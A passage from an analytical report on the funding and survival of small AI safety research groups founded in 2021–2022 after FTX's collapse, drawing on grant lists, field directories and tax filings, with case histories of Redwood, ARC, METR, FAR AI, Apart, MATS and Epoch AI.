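- $180,200 and $100,000 for extra fellows at PIBBSS
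- $80,000 to JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support for health coaching for people in the field
- $72,827 for Conjecture to run a two-day workshop with Japanese researchers
- $72,000 for an event for winners of an ARC research contest, which a longer write-up in the same report puts at $54,543
- $33,762 to Stuart Armstrong, a founder of Aligned AI, to set up an alignment research company

The LTFF also supported the cohort indirectly by funding people the new groups had trained. Seven of its grants, totalling about $461,000, went to MATS participants continuing their research after the programme, which is more than the $343,000 it gave MATS itself. MATS would have been less useful to its students if they had no way to continue afterwards, so a shortage of money at the LTFF could harm the programme even if MATS's own grants were safe.

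Caleb Parikh, who assessed the Conjecture grant, roughly estimated that two concerns made it about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been. He was worried about the company's influence and its chief executive. He also thought that an organisation with flexible money would put forward its most fundable project, then spend the money this freed on something less valuable. This second concern applies to any grant for part of a group's work, and makes it hard to tell what a particular funder's money paid for.

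At least one new organisation on the fund's list matches nothing in the cohort's roster. In March 2022, Jessica Cooper received $234,121 to trial a London organisation intended to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. It may have continued under another name or never got past the trial. A roster compiled from groups that are well known now could easily miss it.

Demand for the LTFF's money grew faster than its income. The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022 its managers raised the standard for applications because less money was available for work on the long-term future. The new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

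The fund's published awards also fell around the time of the collapse, from about $792,000 in October 2022 to $486,000 in November and $257,000 in December, when there were only three. The total recovered to about $1.2 million in March 2023. The fall may not all be due to FTX, because December is often a quiet month and these sums exclude 52 grants that recipients asked the fund to keep out of the report.

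By early July 2023 the LTFF had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending at its recent rate. Its managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had met their standard, and said they hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, thought they would still make several of the delayed grants.

The LTFF depended on the other two funders. Bergal puts Open Philanthropy's share of its 2022 funding at about 45%, slightly more than the 40% in *An Overview*. She also worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the fund. SFF gave the LTFF $2.1 million in 2021, nothing in 2022, and $692,000 in late 2023. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, was a recommender in both of SFF's 2021 rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names him for the second. SFF lets recommenders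 decide whether to publish their ratings, so the list of grants does not show whether he supported the LTFF's application.

In 2023 the LTFF's managers were trying to make the fund more independent of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy agreed to match small donors' gifts two to one for six months, up to $3.5 million, which was about three and a half months of spending at that spring's rate. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* records $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy to the LTFF in 2023, so the fund still relied heavily on Open Philanthropy during the transition.

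The shortage also made Habryka reconsider the fund's stipends. He had set them at about 30% below industry salaries, hoping to attract good researchers without drawing in people who mainly wanted easy money. After FTX failed, he wondered, though he was very unsure, whether much lower stipends would help projects survive sudden losses of funding, even if the field lost some talented people. Small groups face a similar trade-off, since lower pay would extend their runway but make it harder to keep staff who could earn more elsewhere.

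### Open Philanthropy

*An Overview* estimates that Open Philanthropy has given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, roughly 12% of its donations. Its average AI safety grant is $1.67 million but its median is about $257,000, so a few very large grants account for much of the money.

Open Philanthropy was already funding FAR AI and MATS before FTX failed, and it also funded Redwood and ARC. In November 2022 it gave $1.538 million for MATS through AI Safety Support, nearly five times the LTFF's main grant to the programme. It is unclear from the month alone whether Open Philanthropy decided on the grant before or after the collapse.

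In November 2022, after the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected Future Fund grantees whose work fell within its own priorities for the long-term future. It also said it would have to raise its standard for grants in this area because more projects would now compete for its money. It paused most new commitments while it decided on the new standard, and lifted the pause in January 2023.

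A group whose promised Future Fund grant fell through could ask Open Philanthropy for help straight away, though Open Philanthropy did not commit to replacing every grant. A group that had only hoped for a grant was probably worse off, because it had not been promised anything and the largest remaining funder was considering fewer new projects. A pause of about two months would use up most of a three-month runway.

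*An Overview* lists four 2023 grants for groups in the cohort. Epoch AI received $6.9 million in April, the Center for AI Safety $4.0 million in April and FAR AI $460,000 in July. Another $245,000 went to Conjecture in April for MATS, probably for its work in London. The four grants total about $11.6 million, a quarter of the $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year.

The Center for AI Safety may have benefited most from the timing. Its $4.0 million arrived six months before FTX's subpoena request, so the center could plan around the new grant even if it had to repay its FTX money.

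The funders do not seem to have favoured the same groups. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI more in one grant than SFF has ever given it, while FAR AI received nearly eight times as much from SFF in 2023 as from one Open Philanthropy grant. Losing either funder would have harmed some groups far more than others.

Open Philanthropy was limited by staff as well as money. Ajeya Cotra, its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, said in September 2023 that its AI teams were badly short of staff and couldn't assess every plausible application. The LTFF had people to assess applications but too little money to fund the good ones. Either shortage could leave a new group without a grant. At Open Philanthropy, a large grant to an organisation it already knew probably took less staff time than investigating ten new ones, which may have favoured groups established by late 2022.

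### Whether the money fell or moved

| Year | SFF, all causes | LTFF, all causes | Open Philanthropy, AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $19.4M | – | – |
| 2022 | $18.2M | at least $7.6M | – |
| 2023 | $31.2M | $6.7M | $46M |
| 2024 | $40.6M | $8.4M (planned) | – |
| 2025 | $34.3M | – | – |
| 2026 | $63.1M | – | – |

The SFF figures are sums of the rows on its list, and the LTFF's 2022 figure is the sum of its published awards. The other figures come from *An Overview*. Open Philanthropy's annual totals are hard to compare because its grants often cover several years. In 2021, for example, it gave a research centre at Berkeley $11 million to spend over five years.

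*An Overview* says the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023, almost as much as SFF's list shows for all causes. The $30 million includes Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn mostly paid for. SFF also gives two totals for the same round, one with some Lightspeed money and one without it, so two correct figures for a round can differ.

The four funders' combined spending on alignment probably fell in 2023. By August 2022, the Future Fund had given about $32 million to AI safety. SFF gave $18.2 million that year and the LTFF at least $7.6 million, for a total of about $58 million. In 2023 SFF and the LTFF together gave about $38 million. SFF's growth replaced only about two-fifths of the Future Fund's money. Open Philanthropy would have had to spend about $20 million more on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022 to make up the rest. This comparison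 is rough because the SFF and LTFF figures include other causes.

Grantmakers' accounts also suggest that funding fell. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in July 2023 that for several years grantmakers had told him they lacked good projects to fund, but that in the previous month or two they had begun to lack money instead. He was relying mostly on word of mouth, but the LTFF's reserves are firmer evidence and suggest the same thing. The shortage may have come partly from an increase in applicants, which would have strained the funders even if their budgets had stayed the same.

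SFF's giving rose again in 2024, but its main round gave out only $19.9 million. Another $16.6 million went through a separate Initiative Committee, including $4 million to Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal. A special round for hardware that could help control the use of AI chips gave out $4.1 million. A small alignment group applying to the main round would have benefited little from that growth.

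In 2025 SFF recommended $34.3 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis of the 89 organisations SFF supported that year, puts AI's share at 86%, or about $29.5 million. That category includes policy work, journalism and advocacy as well as alignment research. The AI Policy Institute, for example, received $1.6 million, more than any group in the cohort.

The largest change came in 2026. SFF had expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across its rounds, according to a copy of its announcement on the grant-search site Granted AI. Its list now shows $63.1 million. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, joined Tallinn as a donor and accounts for $29.0 million of it. The remaining $34.1 million is almost the same as the 2025 total.

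Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be money that moved from one funder to another. The list can't show whether Moskovitz would otherwise have given the $29.0 million through Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Even if the money is new, it makes the funders less independent than their names suggest. A group with grants from SFF and Coefficient Giving in 2026 may depend on Moskovitz for both.

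SFF's grants to the 2021–2022 groups fell from $9.5 million in 2023 to $2.6 million in 2026, while its total giving doubled. The decline is smaller if the count includes two offshoots: METR, which began as ARC's evaluations team, and the Center for AI Safety's separate Action Fund. With both included, the groups' share of SFF's giving fell from 32% to 8% over the same period.

A smaller grant does not necessarily mean a group was in trouble. Redwood has not appeared on SFF's list since 2023 and MATS is missing for 2026, but either could have had enough money from elsewhere or chosen not to apply. SFF publishes the grants it recommends but not the applications it rejects. A drop in funding is more likely to have affected the work of a group such as ALTER, whose grants fell from $400,000 in 2022 to $82,000 in 2025.

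Newer small groups did better. The LTFF helped to start Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous abilities in AI systems, with $98,000 that it had approved but not yet paid when it published its 2023 report. SFF gave Palisade $370,000 in 2023, $586,000 in 2024, $1.1 million in 2025 and $1.8 million in 2026. About three-quarters of the 2026 amount came from Moskovitz. Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, first appeared on SFF's list in late 2023 and received $829,000 in 2026. By then, groups founded in 2021 or 2022 were competing for grants with younger groups that had never received Future Fund money and so had not lost any.

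## How many groups survived, according to directories of the field

Directories are more direct evidence of survival than grant lists, because their compilers try to include everyone working in the field, whoever funds them. A group can stop appearing on a funder's grant list and still be doing well, as Redwood may have been after 2023. No compiler set out to measure how many groups close, so a survival rate has to be worked out from lists made for other purposes.

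### Who compiled the directories

Thomas and Eli were part of the field they surveyed in August 2022. Thomas wrote about 85% of the survey, mostly while taking part in that summer's MATS programme, and Eli had worked at Ought. They covered 24 companies, laboratories and projects, from DeepMind, with more than 1,000 employees, to one person's summer project. They rewrote part of their entry on the Center for AI Safety after one of its employees commented. They last updated the survey no later than early October 2022, so it describes the field about a month before FTX failed.

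A series of yearly "shallow reviews" began in November 2023. In the first, its main author, who signs as Gavin, complained that most maps of alignment research were out of date and that nobody tracked which projects had been abandoned or renamed. He included any project he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He warned that the review was probably a couple of months behind and contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

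The third in the series, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They say they wrote the text themselves, with some help from language models on the wider project. A commenter from AE Studio, which the review lists, found that three works credited to the company had invented titles and that a listed critique of its work did not exist. Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of the cohort, paid for the review, which is one of the main records of the field.

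The shallow reviews are hard to use for counting surviving groups because each entry is a research agenda, which several groups may share. An agenda can end while its group continues. In 2023, Gavin described Redwood's early attempt to train harmful behaviour out of a model as defunct, but estimated that about ten people were working on Redwood's newer agenda, which tests whether safety measures would hold if an AI system were trying to defeat them. A group could also close while researchers elsewhere carried on with its agenda.

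Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is easier to use because it lists organisations with the year each began and, where relevant, closed. It also estimates each one's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time employees as one. To measure how fast the field was growing, McAleese found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. In September 2025 his list had 70 technical organisations, 67 of them active, with about 600 FTEs.

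A fourth directory, AI Watch, run by Issa Rice, lists people by organisation. Rice last updated it in June 2024, so it can't show which groups were still working in 2025.

As of early October 2026, neither the shallow review nor McAleese's table appears to have a 2026 edition. The next review would normally appear around the end of the year, though its compilers have considered replacing the annual edition with a continuously updated one.

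### Counting back from 2025

McAleese's table has 23 organisations that began in 2021 or 2022. An earlier version had 24, because he had entered Apart Research twice. He marks only one as closed, Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University, which he says ended in 2024. On these figures, 96% survived.

Ten of the 23 are plainly outside the cohort. Eight are university groups, including Bowman's. Another is Anthropic, which is too large, and the last is Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher with a row to himself. The remaining 13 are small independent organisations:

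- ten that are also in the cohort's roster: Redwood, ARC, MATS, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Conjecture, Aligned AI, Epoch AI, Apart Research and PIBBSS
- Constellation, Redwood's shared office
- Lakera, which McAleese lists under AI security
- Dovetail Research, which works on the theory of agents

If Constellation counts as part of Redwood, the number drops to 12. McAleese marks none of them as closed, so the survival rate is 100% either way.

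Even if the list were unbiased, 13 groups would be too few to show that closure is rare. All 13 would survive about a quarter of the time if each had a 10% chance of closing by 2025, and about 5% of the time if each had a 20% chance.

### Why the backward count is too high

Someone compiling a directory in 2025 finds groups mainly through traces that are still visible, such as a website, current staff and recent papers. A group that closed in 2023 may have none of these, and the people who remember it may not think to mention it.

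Suppose founders set up 20 groups in 2022 and five had closed by 2025. If the compiler finds all 15 survivors but only one of the closed groups, the resulting table gives a survival rate of 94% (15 of 16), although the true rate is 75%.

More generally, let S be the true share of groups that survive. Let d be the chance that the compiler lists a closed group, divided by the chance that the compiler lists a survivor. The share of survivors in the table is then S / (S + d(1 − S)). In the example, S is 0.75 and d is 0.2, which gives 0.94. If d is zero, the table shows 100% survival for any S above zero.

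d seems low for McAleese's table. It lists only three closures among 70 organisations, all in 2024, although some of the organisations date from the early 2000s. It seems unlikely that no technical AI safety organisation closed in any other year. More likely, McAleese knew of recent closures at well-known institutions and had no easy way to find older or smaller ones. His separate table of policy, advocacy and other non-technical organisations has no column for closures.

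Encultured AI is the clearest omission for the cohort, since Thomas and Eli listed it in 2022 but neither of McAleese's tables includes it. Ought is also missing, though it is too old for the cohort. If a compiler leaves out an organisation that has closed or left the field, its loss does not lower the survival rate, because the total no longer includes it.

Absence from the table does not prove that a group closed. Nonlinear, AI Safety Support and ALTER are also missing, but SFF was still funding ALTER in 2025. Readers of McAleese's post named several active organisations he had never come across, and one thought dozens were missing. The four missing members of the roster may therefore include both groups that closed and groups he didn't find.

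"Closed" in McAleese's table can also mean that he no longer classifies an organisation as a technical research group. He gives 2024 as the closing year of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but also lists it among the non-technical organisations, as an advocacy group founded in 2024. In the terms used for the cohort, MIRI changed course rather than closed.

### Following the 2022 groups forward

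A fairer method starts with a list made before anyone knew which groups would last, such as Thomas and Eli's survey. The table compares that survey's staff numbers for the seven cohort members it includes with McAleese's numbers for 2025.

| Group | August 2022 | September 2025 (technical FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 2–5 researchers | 2 |
| ARC | 3 researchers | 4 |
| Center for AI Safety | 7–10 FTEs | 5 |
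| Conjecture | about 20 FTEs | 10 |
| Encultured AI | about 3 people | Not listed |
| FAR AI | 4 leaders, perhaps 5 engineers | 15 |
| Redwood Research | 12–15 research staff | 10 |

Six of the seven groups were still on a list of active organisations three years later, a survival rate of 86%. Counting back gives 100%, but the difference is only one group.

The survival rate depends on what counts as a group. Thomas and Eli also listed Byrnes's project and Team Shard. With these two, there are nine small projects from 2021 and 2022 outside universities. Seven of them (78%), including Byrnes's, are in McAleese's table. Team Shard's absence is weak evidence of failure, since an informal team can finish its work and disperse without an organization closing.

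Evidence from 2026 is less complete. FAR AI published an account of an alignment workshop in Seoul in July, and it ran another workshop that year with the Center for AI Safety on ways to verify AI systems. SFF also recommended grants to both groups in 2026. For ARC, Redwood, Conjecture and Aligned AI, the directories' evidence ends in 2025. At least two of the seven groups were therefore active in 2026. Six is more likely, since a lower number would mean that at least one group that had already lasted three years or more closed within about a year.

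Being listed in the table is also only modest evidence that a group was active. McAleese worked largely from websites, and a company as small as Aligned AI could keep its website up for some time after its work had slowed. He put both Aligned AI and Conjecture under "Misc technical AI safety research", a category too broad to show whether either had changed its purpose.

The directories don't make clear whether Encultured AI survived. Rice's AI Watch still listed two people there in June 2024, Andrew Critch and Nick Hay. But it also lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under OpenAI, which he left before Anthropic began. AI Watch has no end date for about two-thirds of its roughly 9,000 positions, so a listing shows that someone has worked at an organisation but is weak evidence that they still do.

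Following groups forward does not fully remove survivorship bias. Thomas and Eli could only list groups they had heard of, and admitted to missing some. They were less likely to have heard of a project that failed within a few months or never found a second grant. The London organisation that the LTFF paid Jessica Cooper to trial is not in their survey. PIBBSS appears only in a closing list of organisations they did not describe.

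Seven groups are also too few for a precise estimate. With six survivors out of seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from about 42% to almost 100%. The directories are consistent with both a field in which groups rarely close and one in which a third of them do.

### What the headcounts can show

FAR AI seems to have grown by about two-thirds, from about nine people to 15. Thomas and Eli counted only its four leaders but guessed that it also had about five engineers, so comparing their count of four with the later 15 would overstate the growth. Rice also lists nine people under FAR AI, but the match is partly luck, because one of them is Nora Belrose, whom Gavin listed in 2023 as part of EleutherAI, another research group.

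McAleese counts five FTEs at the Center for AI Safety in his table of technical organisations and another five in his non-technical table, where he lists it under advocacy. The technical count alone suggests that the center shrank from between seven and ten people to five, but the combined count is ten, so it may not have shrunk at all. Epoch AI also appears in both tables, with five FTEs in the technical one and 20 in the non-technical one.

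Conjecture's fall from about 20 FTEs to ten is harder to dismiss, because both figures use the same unit and the gap is large. But Thomas and Eli seem to have counted the whole company, while McAleese tried to count only people working on technical AI safety. If some employees had moved to commercial products, his number would be lower even if nobody had left. The figures suggest that Conjecture had fewer people working on safety in 2025, but they don't show how many had lost their jobs.

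Estimates of Redwood's headcount vary widely by source. Its tax return for 2022 gave a far higher figure than Thomas and Eli's survey. Gavin's 2023 estimates were about ten people for one agenda and two or three for another, probably with some overlap. McAleese's 2025 figure is ten. Redwood may have lost a few researchers between 2022 and 2025 or kept a steady core.

People with inside knowledge have found large errors in McAleese's staff counts, some too low and others too high. He listed ten FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, where a staff member estimated 18. He listed 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to the risks from advanced AI. The table also included Apart twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and the corrected version has 30. Errors of this size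 can make a group of ten appear to have grown rapidly or nearly collapsed.

Adding the groups' headcounts together does not help much. The six groups in both lists had between 53 and 62 people in 2022. In McAleese's technical table they have 46, or 51 with the Center for AI Safety's advocacy staff. Two errors like the one for the Berkeley centre could account for most of the difference.

The total also leaves out METR, which began as ARC's evaluations team. McAleese lists METR as a separate organisation founded in 2023, with 31 FTEs, while ARC itself went from three researchers to four. If METR is included, the six groups and their offshoot had grown to about 80 people, though this doesn't affect whether ARC itself survived.

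Founding dates need similar care because they determine which groups belong in a backward count. McAleese dates Palisade Research to 2024, but SFF was already funding it in 2023. An error of one year could move a group into or out of the 2021–2022 cohort, though the sources agree fairly well on the founding dates of the cohort's better-known members.

### Comparison with new businesses

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses employers' records to track new private-sector workplaces, which it calls establishments. About six in ten survive for three years and roughly half for five. In September 2025 the seven groups from the 2022 survey were between about three and four and a half years old, so the three-year figure is a fairer comparison than the five-year one, though it slightly favors businesses because some of the groups were older than three.

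Six of the seven groups survived. If each had a 60% chance of surviving, roughly the rate for businesses, about four would be expected to survive, but six or more would do so about 16% of the time. These groups may well have been more likely to survive than ordinary businesses, but this evidence is too weak to establish that.

The backward count would appear to give a much clearer answer. If each of the 13 small organisations in McAleese's table had the same 60% chance of surviving, the chance that all of them survived would be about 1 in 770. That is strong evidence that alignment groups outlast businesses only if McAleese was as likely to list a closed group as a surviving one.

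The comparison has other limits:

- The Bureau starts counting when a workplace first has employees. A directory usually starts when a group has done something noticeable, by which time some of the weakest projects may already have gone. About four-fifths of new establishments survive their first year, so one that has reached its first anniversary has roughly a 63% chance of reaching its fifth, compared with 50% for one that has just opened.
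- Most new businesses are nothing like a research group. The Bureau's figures include restaurants, shops and building firms, which depend on customers from the start. A group with a two-year grant can work for two years without earning anything.
- Some of the cohort would not appear in the Bureau's data as new businesses. Conjecture is in London, and a sponsored project's staff may be on its fiscal sponsor's payroll.

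The Bureau also does not ask whether a business has kept its original purpose. A company that gave up alignment research to sell something else would count as a survivor if it still had employees. If Encultured AI did this, all seven groups from the 2022 survey would have survived by the Bureau's standard, but only six would still be listed as doing AI safety work.

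## Case histories of groups that continued

Eight groups in the cohort appear to have continued: Redwood Research, ARC, FAR AI, Apart Research, MATS, Epoch AI, ALTER and PIBBSS. The evidence for 2026 is much better for some of them than for others. Directories can show that a group still exists, but not how close it came to closing. Tax filings and the groups' own accounts give a better idea of that.

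### What filings, posts and appeals can show

Most American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, which lists their income, spending, reserves (recorded as net assets) and the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff. The form gives a charity less room to present itself optimistically than a blog post does. For example, Redwood's 2023 return lists the months in which four of its technical staff left.

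The returns have several weaknesses as evidence of near-failure. ProPublica explains that a charity with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, and one with revenue below $50,000 only has to confirm that it is still in business. A group that has almost run out of money may therefore report less detail than a prosperous one. Public copies omit donors' names. Sponsored projects don't file their own returns, and groups outside the United States generally file none. The returns also appear late, and the latest ones for Redwood and ARC cover 2024.

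Reserves and spending are a better guide to a group's runway than income. Under standard accounting, a charity usually records a firm multi-year pledge as income in the year the donor makes it, so the next year's income may be close to zero while the group still has plenty to spend.

Groups write posts mainly to attract staff, donors or readers. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announces that he is running the organisation again, argues that the field undervalues its kind of work, and invites applications. But he gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Such posts are probably reliable about who works at a group and what they plan to do, but they are much less likely to mention a layoff or a refused grant.

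Fundraising appeals are more likely to say how many months of money remain, but the people who write them have a reason to make the shortage sound urgent. Some updates also serve as fundraising appeals. For example, ALTER's 2026 update reports funding for more than two years and then explains what the group could do with more.

### Redwood Research

At the end of 2022, weeks after FTX failed, Redwood had $10.9 million in reserve, enough for about ten months at that year's rate of spending. The figures in the table are from ProPublica, with executives' pay and other salaries combined.

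| Year | Contributions | Spending | Salaries | Reserves at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9M | $2.3M | $0.7M | $11.6M |
| 2022 | $12.0M | $12.8M | $5.1M | $10.9M |
| 2023 | $9.4M | $12.6M | $3.3M | $8.3M |
| 2024 | under $0.01M | $2.9M | $0.7M | $6.5M |

Redwood's payroll shrank in 2023 although donors gave it $9.4 million that year. Four technical staff left, two in June, one in July and one in November. The filing doesn't include reasons, so they may have resigned or been laid off. A sudden loss of income is an unlikely cause, but the leaders may have wanted to stop spending more than they raised. Over the same period, Redwood moved to its newer research agenda, AI control.

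The fall in total spending exaggerates the cut to research, because Redwood's shared office, Constellation, became a separate organisation. In 2022 Redwood's payroll included the head of Constellation's operations. In 2023 he and two other Redwood managers also received a total of about $245,000 from a related organisation, probably Constellation. Redwood's debts and other liabilities then fell from $3.7 million to $63,000 during 2024, possibly because Constellation took over an office lease.

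In 2024, Redwood spent $2.9 million more than it took in, which should have reduced its reserves to $5.4 million, but it reported $6.5 million. The extra $1.1 million may also result from the separation.

Redwood saved money by employing fewer people and does not seem to have cut its leaders' pay. It paid Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, about $272,000 in both 2023 and 2024, and Ryan Greenblatt, who became chief scientist, about $315,000. Those two and Fabien Roger, a researcher who left in July 2024, earned $729,000 of the $742,000 that Redwood paid in salaries that year. Redwood had ten people in the 2025 directory, so the others were probably contractors, had another employer or joined later.

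At the end of 2023, Redwood's reserves would have covered about eight months of spending at that year's rate. At the end of 2024, they would have covered more than two years at the new, lower rate, although Redwood had raised only $9,659 from donors that year. Someone who looked only at its income would have thought the group was about to close. Redwood may have decided not to seek money in 2024, or earlier grants may have covered several years.

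Redwood also lost its board ties to Open Philanthropy, its largest likely source of money. Holden Karnofsky left the board in November 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaker, left in August 2024. Their departures may have had nothing to do with the drop in contributions, since a grantmaker can leave a board to avoid a conflict of interest over a future grant.

Redwood's position in late 2026 is less clear. In June, Greenblatt still described himself as its chief scientist, but METR, the group that began as ARC's evaluations team, later listed him among its own technical staff. METR also lists Cotra. If Greenblatt's move is permanent, Redwood has lost its chief scientist, a serious loss for so small a group. The move would not amount to a merger unless the rest of the staff and the research programme followed him, so Redwood still counts as having continued.

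### The Alignment Research Center and METR

Donors gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about $476,000 in 2021. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* puts Open Philanthropy's support at just over $260,000 by July 2022. ARC spent $1.4 million that year, according to Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center*.

| Year | ARC contributions | ARC spending | METR contributions | METR spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
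| 2021 | $0.5M | – | – | – |
| 2022 | $4.5M | $1.4M | – | – |
| 2023 | $10.0M | $6.3M | – | – |
| 2024 | $5.2M | $9.1M | $13.6M | $8.2M |

Siviq's copy of ARC's later accounts implies that ARC had about $3.4 million in reserve at the end of 2022. If that included the $1.25 million from FTX that ARC had set aside, it had about $2.1 million to spend, enough for 18 months at its 2022 rate of spending but only four months at the rate it reached in 2023. Losing the FTX grant did not threaten ARC's existence, but its expansion depended on donors giving much more in 2023, which they did.

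Most of that expansion was in evaluations. In 2022 ARC, until then a small theory group under Paul Christiano, hired Beth Barnes to explore how outsiders could test advanced AI models, according to an announcement quoted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. Christiano continued to work on theory. According to an early description of the project by METR, he and Karnofsky were its advisers, and it was largely separate from ARC's other work.

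The ARC Evals team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to become an independent charity. About two months later it took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. ARC completed the legal separation in May 2024. It gave the new charity $4.5 million in cash and about $77,000 in other assets, and METR still owed ARC $490,000 at the end of the year.

The separation makes ARC's 2024 accounts easy to misread:

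- ARC's spending rose by 44%, but half of it was the transfer to METR. Another $2.1 million went on evaluations before the teams separated. ARC spent only about $1.9 million on its theory programme, plus some share of $0.5 million in overheads.
- Its return lists 38 employees, the same number as Redwood's for 2022. Most of them probably worked on evaluations. It also lists 82 people outside the United States, but these were contractors who received about $357,000 in total.
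- Adding the two organisations' spending gives $17.3 million. This counts the transfer twice, and the correct total is about $12.7 million, roughly double what ARC spent in 2023.

ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR finished 2024 with $5.4 million in reserve, about eight months of spending. The transfer from ARC was probably about a third of METR's income that year, so METR had already raised around $9 million elsewhere. By late 2026 it listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. METR names the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as its first institutional-scale donor. SFF is now one of many funders, which also include several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute.

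METR does not take money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Its separation from ARC may have made its independence easier to defend. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If METR were still part of ARC, Christiano would head the organization while helping to oversee a company whose models it assesses.

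ARC itself has stayed small. In 2024 its theory team hired three full-time researchers and hosted about eight visitors. Jacob Hilton, who ran ARC while Christiano worked for the US government, received no pay rise when he moved up from researcher. ARC finished the year with $3.3 million in reserve, enough for about 16 months of theory work and overheads at its 2024 rate of spending.

ARC had three researchers in August 2022. In autumn 2026 it listed five full-time researchers and one person in operations. Only Hilton and Victor Lecomte remain from the five researchers in the 2024 return. The current five also include Christiano, who has returned and expects ARC to grow rapidly. He wants to hire a chief of staff and someone to automate more of the research.

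ARC's greatest risk now may be scientific. The group plans to find explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour, then use them to detect and correct misalignment. This depends on a computer being able to find such explanations about as easily as training produces the behaviour, which Christiano thinks is less than 50% likely. He thinks that if the plan fails, ARC may well know within 6 to 12 months. ARC could then have to choose another agenda or close while it still has money.

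### FAR AI

FAR AI's first recorded funding came from Open Philanthropy in 2021. When FTX collapsed, FAR AI had about nine people and had been an independent charity for only a month. It received $524,000 from SFF late in 2022, which would have covered nine people for about three and a half months at $200,000 per person per year.

In 2023, SFF and Open Philanthropy together recommended about $4.0 million for FAR AI. This covered more than two years of costs for a group of nine and removed any immediate danger to its survival. FAR AI used its larger income to grow, and the 2025 directory listed 15 technical staff.

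SFF's grants to FAR AI then fell by 89%, from $3.6 million in 2023 to $383,000 in 2024. This was probably more dangerous than November 2022 for a group that had been hiring. On the same assumption, a payroll of fifteen would cost about $3 million a year, and SFF's $919,000 in 2025 would have covered less than a third of that. FAR AI must have found most of its money elsewhere or drawn on the 2023 grants. It was still running workshops in 2026.

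FAR AI also has a connection to METR. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, appears in METR's 2024 filing as an unpaid director.

### Apart Research

Apart started in 2022 with little institutional money. Its earliest recorded grant is a $95,000 award from the Future Fund, which may not have paid all of it by November.

Apart's next large recorded grant was $294,000 from SFF in 2024. But the corrected 2025 directory lists 30 full-time equivalents at Apart, who would cost about $6 million a year at $200,000 each, twenty times the SFF grant. Many of them may have been part-time, low-paid or unpaid, which would be natural for an organisation that runs short research contests and mentors the participants. Apart could also have had other large donors.

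An organisation that depends on volunteers can survive a funding gap that would force one with a large payroll to lay people off, but it can also lose its people without announcing anything. Apart counts as having continued, based on the 2025 directory. It received nothing from SFF in 2025 or 2026, so its present condition is less certain than FAR AI's.

### MATS

MATS survived by changing hosts. In its first two years it relied on at least four other organisations: the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, AI Safety Support and, probably for its London work, Conjecture. AI Safety Support received the largest grant for MATS, from Open Philanthropy, in the month FTX failed.

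The arrangement exposed MATS to its hosts' problems. The Future Fund's list included $200,000 for AI Safety Support. If the FTX estate had demanded that money, its claim would have been against the organization that also held MATS's largest grant. Money restricted to one project may have some protection from such a claim, but a host in a legal dispute can still be slow to pay stipends and salaries.

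By 2025 MATS had about 20 staff. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $4 million a year before any student stipends, so SFF's $289,000 that year can have covered only a small part of MATS's costs. The programme was still running in 2026. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes mostly theoretical projects that students could do with ARC as mentor. It lists Hilton as vice-president of research, the post he holds under Christiano, so it almost certainly dates from after Christiano's return.

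### Epoch AI

Epoch AI was less than a year old when FTX collapsed. It probably had little in reserve, and it relied on a fiscal sponsor. Five months later, Open Philanthropy gave it $6.9 million, by far the largest single grant to Epoch on record.

Based on the 2025 directory's two tables, Epoch may have had about 25 people by then. At $200,000 each, they would cost $5 million a year, and the 2023 grant would have covered them for less than 17 months. The grant would have lasted longer because Epoch was smaller when it received the money, but Epoch must have raised more by 2025. SFF's $646,000 in 2026 would cover about seven weeks of that payroll.

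This history includes no notable layoffs or emergency appeal. The main danger was dependence on Open Philanthropy. If it had declined to renew its funding after 2023, SFF's grants at their later size would have supported three people.

### ALTER and PIBBSS

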